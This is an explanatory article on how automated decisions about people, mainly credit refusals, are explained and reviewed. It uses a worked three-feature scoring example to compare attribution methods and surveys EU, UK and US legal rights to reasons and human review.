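# Explaining and Reviewing Individual AI Decisions: Feature Attribution, Rights to Reasons and Human Review

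## How a model's prediction becomes a decision about a person

Banks, employers, landlords, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to help make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a flat, a benefit or a hospital bed. EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a page from a US digital-rights group, adds courts, police and social media platforms to the list. Explaining one of these decisions means describing how the data about a person led to their result. Reviewing it means having someone with the power to change the result re-examine the case. Several laws now entitle people to some explanation and review, and a large technical literature offers methods for producing the explanations.

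In an ordinary case, a bank refuses a loan and sends the applicant a letter. The applicant may want to know which data the bank used, what in them lowered the score, whether they were correct, and whether every item should have counted. The applicant may also want to know who at the bank, if anyone, can change the outcome. Much of the technical work addresses only what lowered the score. The other questions become clearer when one follows an application through the lender's process.

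### From data to score

A lender's data usually come from the application form, a credit bureau's report and the lender's own records. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes the traditional way of turning these data into a score. It is a chapter of the examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, and its text dates from March 2007. The developer takes a sample of past cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applicants whom the lender turned down. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the developer has to infer it. The developer may start with hundreds of candidate items and keeps the much smaller group that best separates good accounts from bad. These might include past repayment, current debts or time with the present employer. Each possible answer earns a number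 of points, and a new applicant's score is the sum.

The inputs to a model are called its *features*. Some come directly from the file, and the lender's software calculates others. For example, it calculates a debt-to-income ratio by dividing debt by income, and either figure or the division can be wrong. Newer models can also have too many features to check by hand. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) reports that examiners from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found credit scoring models with more than a thousand variables.

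Three features are enough to show most of the difficulties. Take an invented lender, which will serve as the example throughout, with this model:

score = 70 − 5I − 10D − 8L − 5(I × D)

Here I is 1 if the applicant has a low income, D is 1 if the applicant has high debts, and L is 1 if the credit file records a late payment. Each is otherwise 0. The score is 70 for an applicant with none of these problems, who is the *reference*, the case used for comparison. Approval needs a score of at least 60. The applicant in the example has all three problems and scores 70 − 5 − 10 − 8 − 5 = 42, 18 points short.

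The last term is an interaction between income and debts. High debts cost 10 points for someone whose income is adequate and 15 for someone whose income is low. Those extra 5 points belong to the two features jointly, so any method that gives each feature a number of its own has to divide them somehow. (Shapley values, which average over the orders in which one can add the features, are a common way of doing it.) With three yes-or-no features there are only eight possible applicants:

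| Low income | High debts | Late payment | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 70 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 65 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 60 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 62 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 57 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 52 | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 50 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 42 | refuse |

In effect, this lender accepts applicants with any one of the problems and refuses anyone with two. That rule isn't immediately obvious from the formula, and it also depends on where the lender set the threshold.

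### From score to decision

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps from a prediction, such as the 42, to a decision, such as the refusal. Personal data yield a risk score, a threshold turns the score into a label such as "high risk", and a person or system then acts on the label. In lending, the data are a credit history, the predicted outcome is default within two years, and the action is an approval or an interest rate. The organisation's policy determines whose cases get a score, whether staff see it and what they may do about it. Raji and colleagues mention a law under which judges must either follow a pre-trial risk score or record why they did not. The same score would have less influence in a court where judges could ignore it without giving a reason.

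The threshold is a business choice. According to the FDIC, a bank picks its cut-off by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the extra losses, and it can lower the cut-off when it wants to grow. If the invented lender dropped its threshold from 60 to 55, an applicant with a score of 57 would go from refused to approved with no change in the applicant or the model. According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), a cut-off of one half for a predicted probability makes good sense if the two possible mistakes are equally harmful and the model is correctly specified. In lending, the harms plainly differ. A default can cost the bank most of the loan, while wrongly refusing a customer costs it some interest. Any harm to the refused customer doesn't appear in the bank's accounts.

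A person may or may not review the score before the bank decides. At some banks, staff make a further judgement on scores near the cut-off, and staff can sometimes override the score, approving an applicant who missed the cut-off or rejecting one who met it. The FDIC advises considerable caution with overrides, since a bank that often overrides its scores has no cut-off in practice. This is sound advice for managing a portfolio of loans, but for an applicant with an unusual history, the override may be the only point at which anyone looks at that history.

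Other systems act on a prediction before anyone reviews it, and sometimes no one ever does. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a system that scores about 4.2 million payments a day on 87 features and blocks suspected fraud within 200 milliseconds, though an analyst can override it. About 0.08% of payments are fraudulent. The model catches 83% of the fraud, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. At those rates, it would block roughly 1,100 legitimate payments a day before anyone could review them.

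*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system is usually more than its model, since it may combine several predictions and add business rules, blacklists and whitelists. Suppose the invented lender also refused anyone who had applied three times in a month. An applicant refused under that rule could receive a fully accurate explanation of their score that had nothing to do with the refusal.

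### What an explanation can be

A *global* explanation covers a whole model, while a *local* one covers a single prediction. The invented lender's formula is a global explanation. "Low income, high debts and a late payment together took 28 points off" is a local one. It's easy to give one kind when someone needs the other. For example, a lender could truthfully say that debts carry the most weight in its model, but that wouldn't tell an applicant with low debts why they were refused.

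Explanations also differ in where they come from. In an *interpretable model*, a person can read the formula or the rules directly. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of logistic regression, long familiar in credit scoring, and adds that reading it still takes some expertise. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, or the 250 decision trees in the fraud system. For such models developers use *post-hoc explanation*, in which a separate algorithm works out afterward which features mattered or what change in the input would have changed the output. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, observe that researchers often use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably.

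Afroogh and colleagues also argue against the post-hoc approach as a whole. If the simpler stand-in matched the original model completely, people could read the stand-in instead, and there would be no black box to explain. So the stand-in must be unfaithful, or at best its faithfulness is unknown. This argument is strong against claims to have summarised an entire complex model, but much weaker against narrow claims about one case. For example, anyone with access to the model can check the claim "Without the late payment, the score would have been 50" by running the model again without that payment, however opaque the model is.

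Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. An explanation can be faithful without being understandable, or the reverse, as Martens and colleagues show with examples from credit. A notice that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it is clear but false. A chart of SHAP values (estimated Shapley values) may be correct but mean nothing to the applicant who receives it.

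Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because reasonable tests disagree. Two of the tests that Shanklin and colleagues compare disagree even in the three-feature example. Suppose the lender wants to know whether low income or the late payment is the better single reason to name. The *sufficiency* test keeps only the named feature and measures how much of the deduction remains. The late payment alone takes off 8 points and low income alone takes off 5, so the late payment is the better reason by this test. The *comprehensiveness* test starts from the full case and measures how many points are restored when the named feature is removed. Removing the late payment restores 8 points, but removing low income restores 10, because this also removes the interaction, so low income is the better reason by this test. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice between such tests needs a justification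 from the setting in which people will use the explanation. The example supports this conclusion, since both results are correct and the formula doesn't determine which comparison is the right one.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", but people who receive explanations readily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. One reason to keep the questions separate is that, for many tasks, several models reach almost the same accuracy while relying on different features (Vidal and Ferry, 2026, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*). Two lenders with equally accurate models could therefore refuse the same person for different reasons, and both could explain their decisions faithfully.

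### Four questions about one refusal

Discussions of explanation often run together four questions that need different evidence:

- What moved the score?
- What would change the decision?
- Were the data true?
- Is the rule justified?

The evidence for the first question is the model itself, and the answer is usually a *feature attribution*, a set of numbers measuring how much each feature moved the prediction from the reference. The applicant scored 28 points lower than the reference, someone with none of the three problems. The numbers would be different if the reference were, say, an average successful applicant.

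The largest contribution to a score doesn't show what would change the decision. High debts contribute most to this applicant's score, yet clearing them brings it only to 57. As the table shows, no single change is enough to change the decision, but any two are. The applicant may not be able to make those changes, since a bill paid late last year can't now be paid on time.

Neither answer shows whether the data are correct. If the late payment belonged to a stranger with a similar name, the formula would still take off 8 points, and an attribution would correctly show that deduction. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank refuses because of a high debt-to-income ratio. The ratio might be wrong because of a clerical error, an incorrect formula or outdated figures. An explanation of what would have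 changed the result might expose the error, but the bank could find it more reliably by showing her its record and asking whether it is right. Correcting an error doesn't guarantee a different outcome. Without the stranger's late payment, the applicant in the running example has 50 points and is still refused.

No calculation on the model can determine whether the rule is justified, including whether a single late payment should subtract 8 points or whether low income should count once by itself and again through the interaction. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) states that feature contributions do not automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification. Górski argues that a right to explanation in consumer credit should include the legal justification as well as the technical account.

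Scholars disagree to some extent about whether a justification has to fit the individual case or the model's use across a whole population. Huang and Grote take the second view, and place the burden on developers and institutions to show that the model is reliable and its use fair. They distinguish justification from *recourse*, which aims at a better decision next time, and from contesting, which aims to undo a decision already made. Showing that a model is generally reliable does require evidence from across a population, and that evidence can reveal poor performance. Raji and colleagues describe a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis that had good reported performance but missed 67% of the patients with the condition in an outside evaluation. But even a model that is reliable overall can be wrong about one person for a reason that the person can name. In another of Huang and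 Grote's examples, a model plausibly predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. This vegan, however, has thalassaemia, a condition in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the prediction should be rejected even though the general case for using the model still holds.

### Who asks, and what they need

The *affected person* may want any of the four answers, and often wants to know first why the system exists. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 lay people about either an employment-prediction algorithm or a health wristband for older people, and let them ask anything before deciding whether to adopt it. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, which a list of feature contributions would not have explained, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it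 worked. The group was small and nobody was disputing a refusal, so the findings are better evidence of what people ask about a system than of what they need to challenge a decision.

For a long time, such lists didn't reach the people affected. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that engineers and data scientists were by far the main users of explanations of single predictions, which helped them check models before release.

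A *professional user*, such as a doctor, loan officer or fraud analyst, has to decide whether to act on a prediction, often quickly. A doctor, for example, needs to see whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation does direct harm here because it can persuade the doctor to rely on the model for the wrong reasons.

The *reviewer*, who examines the decision afterwards, needs the data as they stood on the day, the score, the threshold and a record of what the staff did with them, and the model can't supply all of this. Huang and Grote exclude cases in which a person makes the final decision because these are harder to contest. A loan officer may misuse a sound score or correct for a flawed one, so anyone challenging the result has to find out both how the model produced the score and how the officer reasoned.

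*Regulators* look across many decisions at once. In the fraud system, regulators and compliance officers want tamper-evident logs that let them reconstruct any single block, while the analysts want feature-level explanations that help them make good decisions about overrides. In the credit scoring cases, examiners told the lenders to test their methods for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. In April 2026, US bank regulators took a less strict approach to models in general. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, withdrew that office's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and announced new joint guidance that sets no enforceable standards. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so it would seem not to cover a blacklist that rejects an applicant before any scoring.

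## What European and UK law lets a person find out

Suppose the invented lender operates in the European Union and its software refuses the applicant, with 42 points, before any member of staff has seen the file. The applicant can ask the lender how it reached that result and has a right to an answer under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose rulings on EU law bind national courts, decided that it does. Separate laws on consumer credit, AI and platform work create further rights under different conditions, and these are only now starting to apply. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions.

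### When the GDPR right applies

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

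In practice the article bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

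The right to information is in Article 15(1)(h), as part of the right of access, which lets anyone ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation makes Article 22 decisions, its answer must include "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing. It normally has a month to reply and usually can't charge.

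The word "solely" excludes many cases. If a loan officer at the invented lender weighs each application and uses the score as one consideration among several, Article 22 doesn't apply and the lender may not have to explain the model's logic. An officer who merely signs off on whatever the software recommends doesn't count as involved. Even without a right to an explanation, the applicant could still get a copy of their data under the rest of Article 15, discover if the late payment was someone else's, and have any mistakes corrected.

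### From a disputed right to a settled one

The word "explanation" appears in the GDPR only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights by themselves. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi used this to argue that the GDPR contained no right to have a particular decision explained. On their reading, Article 15 entitled people to a general description of how a system works, which an organisation could write before making any decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is "meaningful" only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision, and that this takes more than a general description.

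National courts tended towards the narrower view. According to Górski, the Amsterdam court of appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to give only a global explanation, which discloses the weights that factors carry across all cases but not what counted in the individual case.

The first of two important rulings was about who makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores and sells them to lenders. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA about her score. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. If that had been right, people in her position could have been left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it had bought, and the agency, which could, would have had no duty to do so.

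In December 2023 the Court closed this gap (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into a contract. The ruling brought credit agencies within Article 22 but did not settle how much they had to explain.

### What the Court requires in an explanation

The second ruling, in case C-203/22, came from a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned a customer down because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses creditworthiness, had automatically rated hers as too low. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, recounts that she was puzzled because her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about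 the logic involved, or even a sufficient reason for withholding it. The court that had to enforce this finding didn't know what to order the company to do, so it asked the Court of Justice.

The Court first considered the word "meaningful", which has somewhat different senses across the language versions of the GDPR, and treated these senses as complementary. It then looked at the surrounding articles, which require organisations to give information concisely and in plain language. Finally, it considered the purpose of the information, and this part of the reasoning did the most to settle the old dispute. People need the information to use their rights under Article 22(3) to give their view and contest the decision, and they can't do either effectively without knowing how the organisation reached the decision. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives a right to an explanation of the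 procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to the person's data.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision and how. Giving them an algorithm or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise or intelligible.

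The invented lender's formula is a hard case for this rule because it fits on one line and many people could work through it. But the applicant couldn't learn from the formula alone that the lender recorded a late payment against them, what counts as a low income, or that approval takes 60 points. Those facts are about the applicant's data and the lender's policy, so more detail about the model wouldn't supply them.

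The Court of Justice of the European Union also suggested that an organisation could meet the standard by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation. The commentary presents this as a required part of every explanation. It is safer to rely on the weaker wording in the Court's press release, that informing people about such variations "could in particular be appropriate".

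A reply that followed the suggestion might tell the applicant that the lender used their income, debts and credit file, and found a problem with each. It would also say that they scored 42 and needed 60. Without the late payment, they would have scored 50 and still been refused. With neither the late payment nor the high debts, they would have scored 65. The reply would be short and would give the applicant three facts to check.

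### When the company pleads trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its logic, including which information it considers and how, was a trade secret. Credit agencies have often made this argument, with some success. In the cases that Górski reviews, courts let companies describe the categories of data and the main factors while withholding source code and exact parameters. Companies did not have to disclose enough for people to recalculate their own scores.

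The Court of Justice accepted that data protection isn't an absolute right and that secrets can limit what a person receives. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's protected data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court handling the case. That body, not the company, weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't replace this weighing with a general rule that trade secrets always take priority, and the weighing shouldn't end with the person receiving nothing.

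This procedure helps people, but slowly. Someone who wants more than the company offers has to bring a complaint or a court case, and even then may learn only part of what the authority has seen. Few people would pursue a case through several stages, as the Austrian customer did, over a contract that would have cost €120 a year. The procedure will probably matter most when an authority or a consumer organisation uses one case to change how a company answers everyone.

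### Newer rights for borrowers, platform workers and others

Three newer EU laws also give people a right to an explanation. None of them requires the decision to be fully automated, which is the condition that most restricts the GDPR right.

| Right | What triggers it | What the person can get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision; a chance to give their view; a review | From 20 November 2026 |
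| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision | Formally from 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A decision about a platform worker that an automated system takes or supports | An explanation and a contact person; written reasons for serious decisions, such as closing an account; a review | Through national laws due by 2 December 2026 |

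The credit right will usually be the most useful one to the applicant in the example. As Górski notes, it is much easier to qualify for than the GDPR right, since automated processing need only be "involved". It therefore applies even if an officer looks at each score. The directive also requires lenders to tell rejected applicants when they have used automated processing. However, the directive doesn't cover mortgages, and it takes effect through national law, so a borrower in a country that is late in passing that law may have to fall back on the GDPR.

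The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who get their work through an app, such as delivery riders and drivers, is the most practical of the three. A rider whose account the platform suspends should receive written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. The platform must also let the rider discuss the facts with someone who has the authority and training to do so, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. The GDPR helps the rider less, because Article 22 would not apply if a manager was genuinely involved in the suspension.

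Article 86 of the AI Act covers the widest range of decisions. It applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for recruitment, education, public benefits and credit, but not those for critical infrastructure. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. This wording seems to cover factors outside the model, such as the lender's rule against applying three times in a month, if that rule had led to the refusal.

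Article 86 also has a large exception, since it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides the right there. That seems right for ordinary consumer loans but too broad for credit as a whole. If an officer relying on an AI score turns down a mortgage application, the applicant has no right under that directive and may have none under Article 15(1)(h), so Article 86 could provide the only one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an analysis arguing that the right in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR's equivalent. This is convincing for fully automated decisions, but Article 86 can add more where a person makes the final decision with a system's help,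 as recruiters and benefits officers commonly do.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the main European consumer federation, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment shows how much an Article 86 explanation must contain. The GDPR and the AI Act both use the word "meaningful", and under both the explanation exists so that people can use their other rights. BEUC therefore wants explanations that would let a consumer recognise a breach of the AI Act, such as a lack of human oversight, and report it to the authorities. This is a reasonable extension of the Court's method. BEUC also asks for guidelines telling deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request. That is a proposal for better practice, since Article 86 gives a right to obtain an explanation and doesn't mention an automatic one.

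### Whether the 2026 postponement delays Article 86

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and sources disagree about how this affected Article 86. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that in practice the article follows the new timetable for high-risk systems, which would delay it to 2 December 2027.

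Formally, the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, supports the earlier date for Article 86. It postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems and the main duties of those who build and use them. It doesn't amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 also stands.

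The position is different in practice because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. The postponement alone might not be decisive, since Annex III already lists the uses in question and a court could treat that list as sufficient to identify the systems.

The other reason, which is harder to get around, is the amended Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was already on the market or in use before the postponed chapter starts to apply, the AI Act binds its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Operators include deployers, who owe the explanation. Any Annex III system that a private lender uses today counts as in use before 2 December 2027, so on the plain wording the lender doesn't yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

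The same wording could keep some systems outside Article 86 for years afterwards. A lender that installed its model in 2025 and never significantly redesigned it would stay exempt. According to the regulation's preamble, the exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The text exempts operators from the whole Act except its outright prohibitions, not only from the duties on design. One could sensibly argue that this goes further than the rule's purpose, which is to spare developers from rebuilding old products, since explaining a decision requires no rebuilding. Until a court rules otherwise, though, a person refused by an existing private system would do better to rely on the GDPR or the credit directive.

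### The proposed change to Article 22

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that included a new version of Article 22. The AI Act postponement came from the same package but moved ahead separately.

The main issue is when an organisation needs an automated decision for a contract. On a strict reading, a lender whose staff could make the decision doesn't need to automate it, so it can't use the contract exception. The Commission's proposal would let the lender use the exception even if a human could have made the decision. It would also replace the article's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may make them.

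National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, dropped the Article 22 amendment from their first compromise text. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, reported this with approval in March. By April the governments had restored the amendment in a milder form. According to a note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new text keeps the prohibition, the three exceptions and the language of a right. The looser reading of "necessary" remains in a recital. This would still matter to borrowers, because courts use recitals to interpret such words.

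Another change in the note has had less attention but could affect requests for explanations more directly. It would clarify when an organisation may treat an access request as excessive because the person has an "abusive intention". Under the Council text, an organisation that refuses a request would have to tell the person why. Since Article 15(1)(h) is part of the right of access, a lender might try to use this rule against applicants who ask for explanations to build a legal case. Whether that would succeed depends on the final wording.

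None of this is law yet. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summer 2026 briefing by the law firm White & Case, the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR amendments. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German security consultancy usd expects agreement in the first half of 2027. Until then, the present Article 22 applies.

### The UK's separate rules

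The UK has already gone further than the Council's text. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026.

Article 22A defines the decisions in question as those that have a legal or similarly significant effect and are made without "meaningful human involvement". Article 22B keeps a restriction close to the old one, but mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The general ban no longer applies to decisions that use other data. A British lender can automatically refuse applicants based on income, debts and payment history without having to show that it needs to do so for a contract or has the applicant's consent, provided that it has some other accepted legal basis for using the data.

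In exchange, Article 22C requires safeguards for every such decision. The lender must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government adjust the scheme by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament. A minister could widen or narrow these rights by, for example, specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

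The new articles don't specify what "information about the decision" must contain. The UK has kept its own version of Article 15(1)(h), which refers to meaningful information about the logic. But the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings came after the UK left the EU, so British courts may take them into account but don't have to follow them. A British applicant can therefore rely on the same wording as an Austrian one, but its meaning is less certain in the UK.

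The regulator's best-known advice on the subject is *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, which the Information Commissioner's Office published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It predates the new articles and isn't binding, but it describes a fuller explanation than the legislation does. It lists six kinds of explanation: the reasons for the decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, what the organisation did to make it fair, how safe and accurate the system is, and what effects it may have. Only the first is mainly about how the model produced its output. An organisation that followed this advice would tell the applicant whom to contact and where the late payment came from, which would help them more than a more precise score.

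### Whether any of these laws requires a number for each feature

The EU and UK provisions variously require an account of the logic, the role of the system, the main elements of the decision, or the reasons for it. None mentions feature attribution, SHAP or any other method, and none requires an organisation to state how many points each feature added or took away. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires an organisation to explain how it used a person's data in a way that person can understand, which it can often do in words.

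A lender may still choose to give numbers, and an authority examining a trade-secret claim could decide that a particular person needs to see some of the weights. But giving only numbers would be a risky way to comply. A letter reading "income −5, debts −10, late payment −8, income and debts together −5" is accurate for this applicant, but it omits the threshold and what the lender means by high debts.

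### Whether an explanation gives grounds for a challenge

Górski thinks that, whatever form the letter takes, a lender can give a correct technical account and satisfy the wording of the law, yet still leave the applicant with nothing to argue. He calls this a "regulatory fiction". In earlier studies, even lawyers who tried the methods behind such accounts were unsure how to interpret the results.

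Górski bases his alternative on the way courts work. A judge has to give reasons, consisting of the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but isn't expected to describe what went on in their brain. A judge who relied on an expert can't just report that the expert reached a conclusion. Górski wants a bank that uses a credit score to meet a similar standard, by setting out the facts and the legal and contractual rules and explaining why they led to a refusal.

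The Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which Górski doesn't discuss, addresses part of this. The Court derived the right to an explanation from the right to contest the decision, and stated in a subheading of its press release that the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" it. An explanation that is technically correct but useless for a challenge therefore doesn't satisfy the law. Górski's complaint about current practice may well be accurate, but since February 2025 the practice he describes has been more a breach of the GDPR than a flaw in the regulation.

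The judgment also requires the lender to explain the procedure and principles that it *actually applied*, a safeguard that Górski's proposal lacks. He separates how a decision was made from the reasons later given for it, and suggests that language models could eventually help to write those reasons, though he acknowledges that they can state falsehoods. This separation does limited harm when a judge decides, because a higher court can examine the reasons and overturn the decision if they are bad. But a lender could use it to send out polished justifications that have little to do with why its software refused an applicant.

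Part of his objection still holds. An applicant who learns that a late payment lowered their score by 8 points can dispute whether they paid late, but they may accept that they did and object to losing as many as 8 points. The Court's test, as its press release describes it, doesn't require the lender to justify the number. In guidelines that Górski cites, European data protection authorities say organisations should explain why they consider each category of data relevant. That would oblige the lender to say why late payments matter, though perhaps not why they matter this much.

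To argue that a rule is wrong, the applicant also needs a legal standard, and the Consumer Credit Directive offers more here than the GDPR's right of access. It requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about a person's finances, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. If an explanation revealed that the lender had also used the applicant's social contacts, for example, the applicant could argue that this information should not have been used. A purely technical account would be enough to start that challenge, because the directive already restricts what information lenders may use. The applicant has a much weaker case against the 8 points, since a late payment is plainly relevant to credit and the directive sets no limit on how heavily a lender may count it.

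## What a refusal notice must say in the United States

In the United States, the applicant in the example wouldn't need to make an access request to learn why the lender refused them. Federal law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network makes the decision. No equally broad federal law covers employers or landlords, but Colorado and California are creating duties that will apply to them from 1 January 2027.

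### The reasons a lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Congress amended it in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. This requirement makes it harder for lenders to hide unlawful reasons and helps applicants point out errors or improve their chances next time. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, normally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal notice must either contain the reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

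The notice must give specific reasons for the refusal, including the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is too vague to say only that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. "You scored 42 and needed 60" would therefore be insufficient, even if true.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on Regulation B, and a lender that follows it in good faith has some protection from liability. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason just because it looks odd, so the notice has to include the age of the applicant's car if that lowered the score enough to be a principal reason. If a single factor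 led to an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose it, which would include the invented lender's rule against applying three times in a month.

However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, for example, a notice can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most applicants can guess that their residence was too short, but they may not know whether their car was too old or too new.

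Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants correct errors in the data. A lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit bureau's report must name the bureau and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. If the lender used a credit score from the bureau, it must also disclose that score and the main factors behind it. An applicant whose file contains a stranger's late payment needs to know which bureau to contact more than they need a ranking of the features, because the bureau can correct the file.

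### How a lender gets from a score to reasons

A score doesn't come with reasons attached, so the lender needs a method for choosing them. One simple method is to change one feature at a time to its reference value, run the model again and note how many points the applicant gains. For the applicant with 42 points, the results are:

| Feature changed to the reference | New score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
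| High debts | 57 | 15 |
| Low income | 52 | 10 |
| Late payment | 50 | 8 |

The lender would list debts first, then income, then the late payment. The gains add up to 33 points, although the applicant is only 28 points below the reference. The 5-point interaction between income and debts disappears when either changes, so the method counts it twice. The double counting does little harm in a notice, which ranks the reasons without giving points for them.

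Traditional scorecards allow an even simpler calculation, because each answer adds its own points to the total. Suppose the lender dropped the interaction and rewrote the rest of its formula as a scorecard. Everyone would start with 47 points and could earn 5 for an adequate income, 10 for not having high debts and 8 for a clean payment record. The applicant would earn none of these, score 47 and still be refused.

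The commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons from a scorecard. In one of them, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. If half of all applicants had a low income, a fifth had high debts and a quarter had a late payment, the comparison would be:

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
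| Debts | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Late payment | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Income | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The commentary's other method compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose half of them had high debts as their only problem and scored 60, while the other half had a late payment as their only problem and scored 62. Their averages would be 5 points for debts, 4 for payment record and 5 for income. Low income would then tie with high debts as the top reason, because nobody who only just passed had a low income.

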